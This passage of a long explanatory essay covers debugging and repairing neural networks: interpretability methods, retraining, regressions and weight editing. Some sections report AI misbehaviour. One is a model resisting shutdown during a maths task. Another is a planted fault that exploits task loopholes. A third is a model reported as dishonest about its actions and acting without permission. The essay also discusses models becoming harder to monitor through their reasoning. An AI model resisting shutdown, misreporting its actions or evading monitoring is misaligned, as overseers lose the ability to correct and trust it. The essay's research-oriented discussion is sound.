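| Frost | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Strong wind | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Hail | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Frost and strong wind | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

If relu then turns the negative numbers into zero, any event that occurs alone comes through perfectly. When frost and wind coincide, both come through at half strength. If all three events happen at once, the patterns cancel and nothing comes through. This trade-off is worthwhile as long as the events rarely coincide. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so a language model can make the same trade-off on an enormous scale. Thousands of units can hold far more patterns than there are units, with very little overlap between any two patterns.

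This arrangement makes the network awkward to repair. A person who noticed that *a* is high during frosts might add 0.5 to it to make the frost warning more sensitive. That would raise every frost reading by 0.5, but it would also lower every wind and hail reading by 0.25, and the person couldn't tell this by looking at *a* alone. The bank's analyst could change the coefficient for nurses without affecting anyone else, but this network has no unit that is used only for frost.

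The weather station is still easy to understand because the table explains it, so superposition doesn't contradict Søgaard's hypothesis that small models are never inference-opaque. But it does show why a large network is harder to repair than a program of the same size. If the explanation is right, the network has meaningful parts, but they are not the units or the weights, and training produces no table that lists them.

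### Recovering the parts

Researchers try to reconstruct that table with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that they train on the internal activity of the model they want to study. The procedure has four steps.

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the outputs of the units at one point in the network. Each word, or part of a word, yields a list of numbers, *x*.
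2. They train the autoencoder to turn *x* into a much longer list, *f*, and then to rebuild *x* from *f*. Each entry in *f* is the strength of one candidate concept, or *feature*.
3. The training minimises the error in the rebuilt list plus a penalty for using features, which in a common version is (x − x̂)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, the squared term adds up the errors over all its entries, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. None of the feature strengths can be negative.
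4. Researchers look at the passages on which a feature is strongest and give it a name, or have another AI model do so.

The penalty makes the features useful. Without it, the autoencoder could copy the jumble of the original units into a longer list. The penalty usually leads the autoencoder to rebuild *x* from a few features that each fit well. For the weather station, an autoencoder with three features should recover the patterns for frost, wind and hail, because it can then describe each single event with one feature.

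Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. According to Amodei, some are quite subtle, such as literal or figurative hesitation, and musical genres that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the features found so far are at most about 3% of the total.

An engineer would want to use such features for diagnosis (finding what inside the network produces a failure), prediction (saying how the network will behave on inputs nobody has tried, including after a change) and repair (making the change without breaking something else). A named feature helps with diagnosis if the name is right, but researchers usually choose the name by looking at a sample of text, which can mislead them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott describe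 a 2021 case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that strongly activated one unit in the language model BERT. With a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared and the unit responded most to something else.

Sparse autoencoders have faults of their own. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists features that never become active, features that duplicate one another, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The last fault is a particular problem for anyone who wants a list of a model's parts, because two autoencoders trained on the same model may divide its activity differently, whereas source code contains the same functions for every programmer who reads it.

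Sparse autoencoders have also done badly in at least one practical comparison. Google DeepMind's researchers tested whether they could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, and a simple baseline did better. In March 2025 the team announced that it was making this line of research a lower priority. A method that loses at detection can still be useful for discovery, because a detector requires someone to decide beforehand what to detect. Still, a list of the model's concepts should have helped with spotting harmful requests.

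### Tracing how one answer comes about

A list of features is like an index of a program's variables. To follow a computation, researchers also need to know which features affect which. The basic tool is a controlled experiment inside the network. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, explained one version, called activation patching, to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. Researchers ask a model which sport Babe Ruth plays. They then replace the activity in one part of the model with that part's activity when the question is about Michael Jordan, and change nothing else. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant knowledge. Neuroscientists can't do this, because they can't run the same brain twice with only one thing changed.

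Circuit tracing uses features to draw a fuller map. Researchers first build a stand-in for the model in which features replace the original units. They give it a prompt and record which features become active. For each active feature, they calculate how much each earlier feature strengthened or weakened it, then discard the weak connections and group similar features. This produces a diagram with arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the answer. Because the stand-in is approximate, they then alter some of the diagram's features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the arrows imply.

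Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which, together with one for capitals, activates Austin. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had therefore used the state as an intermediate step and had not simply memorised the answer. The researchers' diagram of the features also contained a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin.

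For this one prompt, the result supports diagnosis and limited prediction. If the model gave the wrong capital, an engineer could see whether it had chosen the wrong state or the wrong city. Repair is harder because of the direct route: the model might still answer Austin after someone weakened the path through Texas. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep most of their behaviour even when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that such alternative routes are common.

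*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the 2025 Anthropic paper that described the Dallas circuit, reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published examples came from that quarter, and even their diagrams captured only a small part of what the model was doing. This limits the method's use for maintenance, because engineers have to investigate failures whether or not they are easy to trace.

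DeepMind researchers had similar trouble with prediction in 2023, when they spent months studying Chinchilla, a larger language model with 70 billion weights. They identified a group of units that seemed to perform one specific task, but those units accounted for less of the model's performance when the researchers changed the task's format slightly. A programmer who had found the function behind a failure would be surprised if it mattered less once the input was rephrased.

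Amodei describes the experiment most relevant to Zhou's challenge. One team at Anthropic deliberately trained a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks. Several other teams then had to find the fault, and more than one succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Allbery thought that diagnosing a hidden fault like this would be far harder with only the weights. But the teams had some advantages over a real maintainer, since they knew the model had a fault and could use methods other than interpretability.

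### AI systems as interpreters

Thirty million features are too many for people to name by hand, so researchers ask language models to suggest names, usually by showing a model passages that activate a feature and asking for one description. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) replaced that single guess with a series of experiments. Their agent proposes several competing explanations of a feature, writes prompts that should tell them apart, runs the prompts and uses the results to revise the explanations. This addresses the problem with BERT, where a pattern held only for the sentences that researchers happened to use.

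Another part of their system searches for features nobody has named. An agent writes sets of prompts, groups those that produce similar activity inside the model, and looks for features that distinguish one group from the others and make sense as a single idea. In tests on Google's Gemma 2 models, the researchers found features specific to particular languages and others relevant to safety. The system's explanations were better than those from single guesses, and it kept a record of its tests, so a reader can judge the evidence for an explanation without examining the weights.

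They also applied it to networks trained so that most of their weights are zero. Each unit in such a network connects to only a few others, so there is much less to trace. Sparse training is the closest method in this field to Newman's advice about design, because it tries to simplify the network during training instead of untangling it later. Barez and colleagues count it among several ways to train for interpretability from the start. The owner of a network already in service would have to train a new one to use it.

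Better explanations of features mainly help with diagnosis. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando make the labels more precise and easier to prove wrong, which is progress, but an engineer would still need to work out how thousands of labelled features combine to produce a particular failure. AI systems have improved so quickly at programming and mathematics that they may soon be much better at working this out too. Even then, when an AI system reports that a model has no fault, people will have to take the report largely on trust.

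### How much of a large model people can hope to understand

Amodei thinks the progress from single units to features to circuits will continue. In his 2025 essay he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. He compares the aim to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a treatment and scanning again to see whether it is working. His main fear is that AI systems will become overwhelmingly powerful before anyone can examine them this way.

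His case rests largely on the trend, and he has a commercial stake in it, since he says Anthropic will try to gain an advantage from interpretability. He also admits that a complete list of features and circuits would not by itself show how to reduce the risks he worries about. 2027 is only weeks away, and the survey by Barez and colleagues still describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap may widen as models grow. One of the open problems they list is when mechanistic understanding is necessary.

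Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the goal makes sense. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, more than a billion times smaller. They argue that if such a short account captured the model's behaviour, it would suggest that a vastly smaller model could do the same job. A short account can describe typical behaviour but has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

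Søgaard makes a milder version of the same point by comparing an explanation to a summary of a book. The shorter it is, the more it omits or distorts. He mentions methods that remove 19 in 20 weights with little loss of performance, but a network of a million weights would still have 50,000 left, far too many to understand. He is more hopeful than Hendrycks and Hiscott because researchers can measure both the length of an explanation and its disagreement with the network, then look for the best compromise.

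The argument about length is convincing against a brief account of everything a model does, but maintenance seldom requires one. No paragraph explains the whole Linux kernel, and programmers can still maintain it because they can usually find a short explanation for one failure at a time. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a network's failures also have short explanations. The Dallas circuit shows that some of a network's behaviour does. Anthropic's method gave no satisfying insight for three quarters of prompts. The method may be immature, or the behaviour may depend on thousands of small influences whose combined effect has no simpler explanation. Present evidence doesn't settle which, and the answer may differ from one kind of failure to another.

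Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They favour *representation engineering*, which starts from patterns of activity across many units, such as a pattern associated with honesty, and doesn't try to explain how individual units produce them. They compare this to the work of meteorologists, who forecast the weather without following every molecule. The approach may well be better for monitoring or adjusting a broad tendency. It is less promising for an engineer who needs to know why a model fails on one unusual input, because patterns chosen for what many inputs have in common are likely to miss what is peculiar to one.

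Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but he has moved towards the middle of this dispute. By 2025, he told Wiblin, he saw interpretability as having a high chance of being a "medium big deal" rather than a small chance of being an enormous one. He does not expect any method to prove that a model is free of deception, since the deception could be in a part that researchers have failed to understand, so he would combine several imperfect safeguards. He also warns that one result can have several explanations. His example is an experiment in editing a model's knowledge, where researchers thought they had replaced a fact but may only have drowned it out.

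His view changed partly because he saw simple tools do well. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recognise one thing, such as a harmful request, from a model's internal activity. Probes have often beaten more elaborate methods. They can detect that something is present without showing how the model uses it, so they are useful for raising an alarm and narrowing down a diagnosis, but most of the repair work remains.

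### Reading what a model writes before it answers

Nanda's clearest success in troubleshooting a model did not require access to its weights. Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In one experiment, a model working through a set of maths problems resisted being shut down, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like an early sign of a dangerous tendency. Nanda's team first read the chain of thought, where the model had written that it couldn't finish the problems if it was shut down. They suspected that the instruction to allow the shutdown conflicted with the instruction to finish the problems, and that the model was prioritising the wrong one. When they added to the instructions that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the resistance fell to zero.

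This covers all three jobs. The text suggested a diagnosis, which was used to predict the effect of a change in wording, and that change repaired the fault. It also resembles ordinary debugging more closely than anything researchers have done with features or circuits. But the repair changed the instructions, not the weights, so the same fault could return with a different prompt.

A chain of thought is text the model produces, and it may leave out what determined the answer, so reading it is not the same as inspecting the program. Nanda helped with a study in which models answered questions such as whether magnesium or aluminium has the bigger atomic number. Some gave inconsistent answers when the researchers swapped the order of the elements, and they wrote arguments for each answer without mentioning the order. He thinks the text can still be good evidence of a complicated plan, because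 a model may be unable to carry out such a plan without writing some of it down.

That safeguard is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are declining, some faster than its researchers expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to improvements in the base model, the network after its initial training on text, and predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through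 their reasoning. If a model like that resisted a shutdown, its chain of thought might not mention unfinished maths problems, and the engineers would have to look for the cause in its internal activity or keep changing the prompt until the behaviour stopped.

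## Repairing a network by retraining it

Engineers usually repair a network by changing its training data and retraining it, which follows Karpathy's advice to collect more examples of whatever goes wrong. They can do this without knowing which weights cause the fault, but they need a good guess about which part of the training caused it.

### The retraining loop

To fix the car that rolled over the line at a stop sign, a carmaker could retrain the car's network. This would take seven steps, any of which can go wrong.

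1. *Notice the behaviour.* A written program that fails often crashes or reports an error. A network usually produces an output that looks normal, so somebody in the car has to spot the rolling stop and think it worth reporting.
2. *Measure it.* Engineers count how often the car fails to stop completely. If they look only at its speed, they will miss the times it stops two metres past the line.
3. *Guess the cause.* Recordings of human drivers are an obvious suspect, since few drivers come to a full stop. But the network may also be recognising the signs too late, or a reward for smooth driving may be too large.
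4. *Change the data or the reward.* The team adds recordings of drivers who stop properly. If these all come from quiet streets in daylight, the car may learn to stop properly only there.
5. *Retrain.* If the new recordings have too little influence, the old habit survives. If they have too much, the car may start stopping at signs meant for a side road.
6. *Test.* Engineers check the stop signs again, then everything else the car could do before. Their tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.
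7. *Release.* Other software may depend on the old behaviour, and the next version of the network may already be in training with the fault still in its data.

When a repair fails, the team often can't tell whether they guessed the wrong cause or made too small a change. In 2020, Devanbu and colleagues described the usual practice as trial and error. Engineers changed the data, the network's structure or the training settings based on their experience, without first identifying the root cause. After release, they did rigorous testing and retraining only when something had gone very wrong.

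Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, asked people who maintain networks what they find hard. They received 228 responses to a sign-up survey, discarded the invalid ones and had interviewed four people by the time they published. All four were academic researchers, and only one also had industry experience. With so few interviews, the study can't show how common a problem is, but it describes the work in some detail.

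Much of the trouble came from data. Interviewees described inputs in the wrong format or in shapes their software couldn't handle, and they often checked the data by hand at each stage. They had tools that could chart a network's accuracy and flag a drop, but these seldom showed the cause. One interviewee wrote scripts that put the details of every failure into a table to look for patterns. Another wanted a tool that would monitor training and suggest a remedy, such as adding more data. A third complained that "every tutorial teaches you how to build a model" but none covers what might go wrong or how to debug it.

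The interviewees doubted that one automatic tool could do all the testing, debugging and repair. One argued that the more such a tool is meant to do, the more assumptions it depends on, and the sooner one of them will fail. AI systems have become much better at debugging since then, so this view may now be too pessimistic. In 2026, OpenAI used an AI system to help find the cause of a strange fault in its own models.

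### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's language models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

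The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI looked for a cause. At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT. One option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to use playful language and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had simply picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

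The instructions explained part of this, but the habit had also grown from one model to the next, so the team suspected the training. In some of that training, the model writes answers to a task, each answer gets one or more automatic scores, called rewards, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward that stood out was one the company had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. It gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

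That did not explain the goblins outside Nerdy, because OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. The team therefore tracked mentions of goblins during training, both with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so the habit had spread to conditions in which nobody had rewarded it.

Reusing the model's own answers could then strengthen the habit. Developers often use answers from one round of training as examples in a later round of fine-tuning. If those answers mention goblins more than usual, the model learns to mention them even more often. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

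OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to avoid the subject. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

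OpenAI found the cause by comparing outputs and rewards, not by reading weights, and its account doesn't identify any weights that produce goblins. It worked backwards from the failure, as a programmer would with written code, but arrived at a reward instead of a line in the program. The evidence for this cause is strong, though a more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and count the goblins in each copy's outputs. OpenAI doesn't report doing this or give figures for a model trained after the repair.

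Most faults would be harder to trace, because searching for a word like "goblin" wouldn't find cases where a model flatters a user or skips a safety check. OpenAI also had its training records, which an outsider with only the weights would lack.

### Why a repair spreads

The goblins could spread beyond the Nerdy personality because a model uses the same weights for every personality. The effects of a repair can spread for the same reason.

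The frost alarm is small enough to show how. Its two numbers are *p* = 3 and *q* = 2, and its output is f(t) = relu(p − t) − relu(q − t). The output at 2.8 degrees was too low, so training raised *p* by 0.08. The next table shows how sensitive the output is to each number at three temperatures, and how the correction changed the output at each.

| Temperature | Change in f per unit of p | Change in f per unit of q | Effect of the correction |
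|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2.8 | 1 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +0.08 |

The output at 0 degrees was already right, but the correction changed it anyway because p matters there too. In general, a small training step on one case changes the output on another by roughly

step size × (p's effect on the first × p's effect on the second + q's effect on the first × q's effect on the second)

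For 2.8 and 0 degrees, the bracket is 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1), which is 1, so the whole correction carries over. For 2.8 and 5 degrees, the bracket is 0, so none of it carries over. A language model has billions of weights, so its bracket has billions of terms, which will seldom add up to exactly zero. A computer can work out the sum for any two inputs, but not for every input that users might send.

Long before large language models, engineers at Google had met a problem that Sculley, Holt and colleagues called *entanglement* in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A machine-learning system mixes its input signals together, so a change to one signal may change how much the system relies on all the others. Changing the training settings or the choice of data may have the same effect. They summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". This is an exaggeration, since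 some changes have no noticeable effect on most outputs, but an engineer can't safely assume that a particular output will stay the same after a change.

Sculley and colleagues warn that training a small second model to correct a faulty network's outputs, instead of repairing the network, only postpones the problem. Suppose a network estimates delivery times two days too short for one region, and a second model learns to add the two days. If somebody later repairs the first network, the second model will still add two days, and the estimates will be two days too long until somebody retrains it as well. Other teams may also be using the first network's estimates without telling its owners, and may have made their own corrections.

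After learning from general text, language models go through several more rounds of training, and each round can damage what earlier ones achieved. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey, describes tests in which training on a series of new tasks weakened a model's general ability, instruction-following and safety training. One remedy is to mix some of the original training into the later rounds, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Mixing reduces the damage, but the developer must still have the original data and pay to process some of it again.

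In September 2026, OpenAI found a more serious regression than the goblins. It cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*. The model had improved on laziness, but it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission. Pearl gives no cause, but training a model to give up less easily might plausibly also make it ask less often. The testing step worked here, because OpenAI found the regression before the public did.

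### Better on average, worse on some cases

A single accuracy figure can hide a large number of regressions. A *negative flip* is a case that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the *negative flip rate* as the fraction of all tested cases that are negative flips.

Suppose a company tests two versions of a network on the same 10,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

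| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,500 | 500 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The company can truthfully announce that it has cut errors by a fifth, from 1,000 to 800. But 500 of the remaining 800 errors are in cases that used to work, so the negative flip rate is 5%. The two accuracy figures are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 800, so the company has to compare the versions case by case to find the actual number.

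These 500 cases may matter more to users than the 700 improvements. People learn where a program is reliable and stop checking it there, and other software may depend on its old answers. A programmer who changed code and saw 500 previously passing tests fail would probably not release the change. Yan and colleagues say the risk of such failures is why companies update trained models only sporadically, even though researchers keep publishing improvements.

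Regressions appear even when nobody changes anything on purpose. Yan and colleagues compared two networks that had the same architecture and training images and differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the pictures. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one network with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of all pictures without improving overall accuracy.

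Language models show the same pattern from one version to the next. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested successive releases of several open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than its predecessor, Qwen2.5, on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. Yet Qwen3 wrongly answered 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. On a question about the loudest animal on Earth, for example, the answer changed from the blue whale to the howler monkey.

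That is 29% of the earlier correct answers, or 12% if the rate is taken over all the questions, as Yan and colleagues define it. The models had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning, and the old one was right only about 42% of the time. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and the flips were concentrated among its low-confidence answers. On school-level maths problems, where both models wrote out their reasoning, the new one missed only 31 of the 1,196 problems the old one had answered correctly. All the models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so the rates may differ for the largest models.

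Sometimes the lost cases have something in common. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, published in October 2026, examined language models that judge whether a document answers a search query. The researchers had another model sort thousands of regressions by cause, then checked 50 of them by hand. With one of the two prompts they used, most regressions happened because the judging model focused on particular words and missed what the whole document was about. An engineer can start from a pattern like this, because it suggests which examples to add.

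### Reducing regressions and what it costs

Most methods for avoiding negative flips train the new network to agree with the old one where the old one was right.

Yan and colleagues did this with *focal distillation*. Ordinary training penalises a network for giving wrong answers. Their method adds a second penalty for each example,

(α + β·c) × d

where d measures how far the new network's output is from the old one's, and c is 1 if the old network was right and 0 if it was wrong. The engineer chooses α and β. If β is zero, the new network learns to copy the old one's mistakes along with everything else. A large β makes it copy mainly the correct answers. When the researchers retrained a network of the same shape on the same images, this reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

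Yan and colleagues got an even lower rate, 1.70%, by replacing each network with an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged. Averaging cancels many of the random differences between training runs. But the ensemble had 187 million weights instead of 12 million, and the owner has to use all of them for every picture. They considered this too much computation for large-scale use.

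Real updates usually add something new, which makes regressions harder to prevent. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, started with a network trained on half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and replaced it with one trained on all of them. Without a countermeasure, the negative flip rate was 9.15%. Yan and colleagues' method, which had removed nearly two thirds of the flips in the easier test, removed only about a sixth here.

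New categories cause flips partly because they can make a network less confident about the old ones. A network that has learned to recognise cats, for example, may become less confident about them once it also has to recognise dogs. Ricci and colleagues therefore add a bonus to the network's score for every new category during training. To classify a cat correctly despite the bonus for dogs, the network has to score cats above dogs by a wider margin, which remains after training, when the researchers remove the bonus. The bonus alone would leave the network weak on the new categories, so they also train it to agree with two other networks where those are right: the old network, and a new one trained on all the categories in the ordinary way.

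This reduced the negative flip rate to 6.09% and left the overall error rate almost unchanged at about 33%. The owner has to train an additional network and find a suitable size for the bonus, which was 4 for one collection of images and 1.5 for another. The improvement is useful, but about two thirds of the regressions remain.

Another method, mentioned in *RAGFlip* (2026), mixes the old and new weights to keep most of the improvement while losing fewer correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes researchers who set a limit, possibly zero, on the negative flip rate and then train towards it. It also mentions systems that keep the old model running and choose between its answer and the new one's for each case. These systems have to run two models and need a way of choosing between their answers.

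Sheng and Lu tried to find a reliable way to make that choice. On multiple-choice questions, a low-confidence answer from the new model was the best warning of a negative flip. On harder maths and programming tasks, comparing the probabilities the two models assigned to the same answer was often more useful. The researchers then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model in three tests. Only one test showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three tasks, on a set of 164 programming tasks. They had picked the signals after seeing the results, so an engineer choosing in advance might do worse.

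An owner who discovers a regression after release can train the network further to recover what it lost. But as *Beyond Learning* (2026) points out, this usually requires more data for the particular task and takes too long for an urgent repair.

### When adding examples works better than rewriting rules

For some faults, retraining still takes less work and is more reliable than changing written rules. One of Zohra and Johnson's interviewees had a network that was especially bad at identifying names that sounded like they came from a certain ethnic group. The interviewee found more datasets with a high proportion of such names and retrained the network.

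A programmer with a rule-based program could add the missing names to a list, but the list would not cover unusual spellings or names nobody had thought of. The program would also need rules for words that are only sometimes names, such as Will, Grant and Rose, and each new rule could break sentences it used to handle correctly. A network can learn from the surrounding words, so it may recognise a name it has never encountered. The person repairing it needs to know where to find good examples, but not how names work in the language. Zohra and Johnson give no accuracy figures for this repair, and the network may have become worse at other names, but writing the rules by hand would hardly have been safer.

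Comparing retraining with editing a clear rule is often unfair, because networks mostly do jobs for which nobody can write clear rules. Sculley and colleagues acknowledged this in the paper where they warned of entanglement.

Retraining works best when the fault comes from a gap in the examples, when engineers can easily collect what is missing and measure the result, and when users can tolerate a few new errors elsewhere. The name recogniser appears to have met these conditions. The habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's case did not come from a gap in the examples. Adding text without goblins might have weakened the habit, but further training would probably have brought it back as long as the Nerdy reward stayed in place.

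## Editing weights directly and patching around the model

A programmer who repairs written code can find the lines that cause a failure, change only those, and predict the effect by reading the code that depends on them. Retraining a network guarantees none of this, so researchers have tried to repair networks by changing a few chosen weights. Companies that need a quick repair often leave the weights alone and change the software around them. This section compares both methods with what the programmer does.

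### How ROME rewrites a fact

Model editing changes chosen weights directly to alter one behaviour. Most of the research deals with single facts, which are easy to state and test. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first ran a model three times to find where it recalls a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle.

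1. They gave the model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. The model answered "Seattle".
2. They ran it again after adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". This usually destroys the answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored the recorded activity at one point in the network. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that point carries information about the fact.

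They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single location in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

ROME then edits one matrix, or table of weights, in those layers. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix, W, as a memory. It receives a list of numbers *k* that identifies the subject and returns a list *v* that carries facts about it, so Wk = v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a new list, v\*, that would make the model answer "Paris". It then replaces W with

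W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here k\* is the list for the Space Needle, v\* is the output the edit should produce, and v\* − Wk\* is the gap between that output and the one W gives now. C summarises the lists that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text and steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*.

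The edit also affects other subjects. Suppose we leave out C and the list for the Space Needle is (1, 0). A subject whose list is (0, 1) doesn't change, because the two lists have nothing in common. A subject whose list is (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. The correction to the frost alarm spread from one temperature to another for the same reason.

Early edits looked precise. Meng and colleagues inserted 2,000 false facts, one at a time, into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they rephrased the question. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer was still more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on each fact did about as well on the first two measures, but similar subjects kept the old answer only 10.3% of the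 time.

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them. They also found that edits work in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location does not update the model's answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark, which requires a separate edit.

### Whether an edit corrects the fact or overrides it

If ROME worked like a repair to written code, it should work best in the layer where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For most layers, there was almost no relationship between how strongly tracing linked a fact to a layer and how well an edit there worked. At the layer ROME normally edits, the relationship was slightly negative. Some layers were better to edit than others, but these were the same regardless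 of the fact. A programmer who could fix a fault by editing nearly any file, whether or not it contained the faulty line, would suspect that the edit was overriding the fault. Nanda raised the same suspicion about one such experiment.

As one would expect, an override often leaves the consequences of the old fact in place. Cohen, Biran and colleagues built a test of 5,000 edits to check this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). If the footballer Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, for example, his league and country of residence should change too. The editing methods usually changed the fact itself but often got its consequences wrong. Later methods still have this problem. In tests reported in *SUIT* (2025), a newer method called AlphaEdit got 21% of simple logical consequences right. It got none of the questions right that reach the edited fact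 through another subject, such as who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are after an edit to Prince's siblings. The sample was only 100 edits, all to well-known subjects, which tend to have the most consequences.

Researchers have made some progress by also editing the consequences of a changed fact. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a method that scored 9.4% higher than the best earlier one on questions needing two to four steps. But the researchers gave the method a list of related facts that had to change and others that had to stay the same. Someone editing a network has to write that list, while a programmer can get much of it by searching the code for whatever uses the changed line.

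Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used even simpler questions in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. They applied nine editing methods to facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, which an edit changes from French to English, then asked the edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one standard collection of facts, a Llama model edited with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that handles many facts at once, gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary questions and 69.4% of the negated ones. The paper reports a complete collapse on all four collections, which is too strong, since the rate for negated questions was below 10% on one of them.

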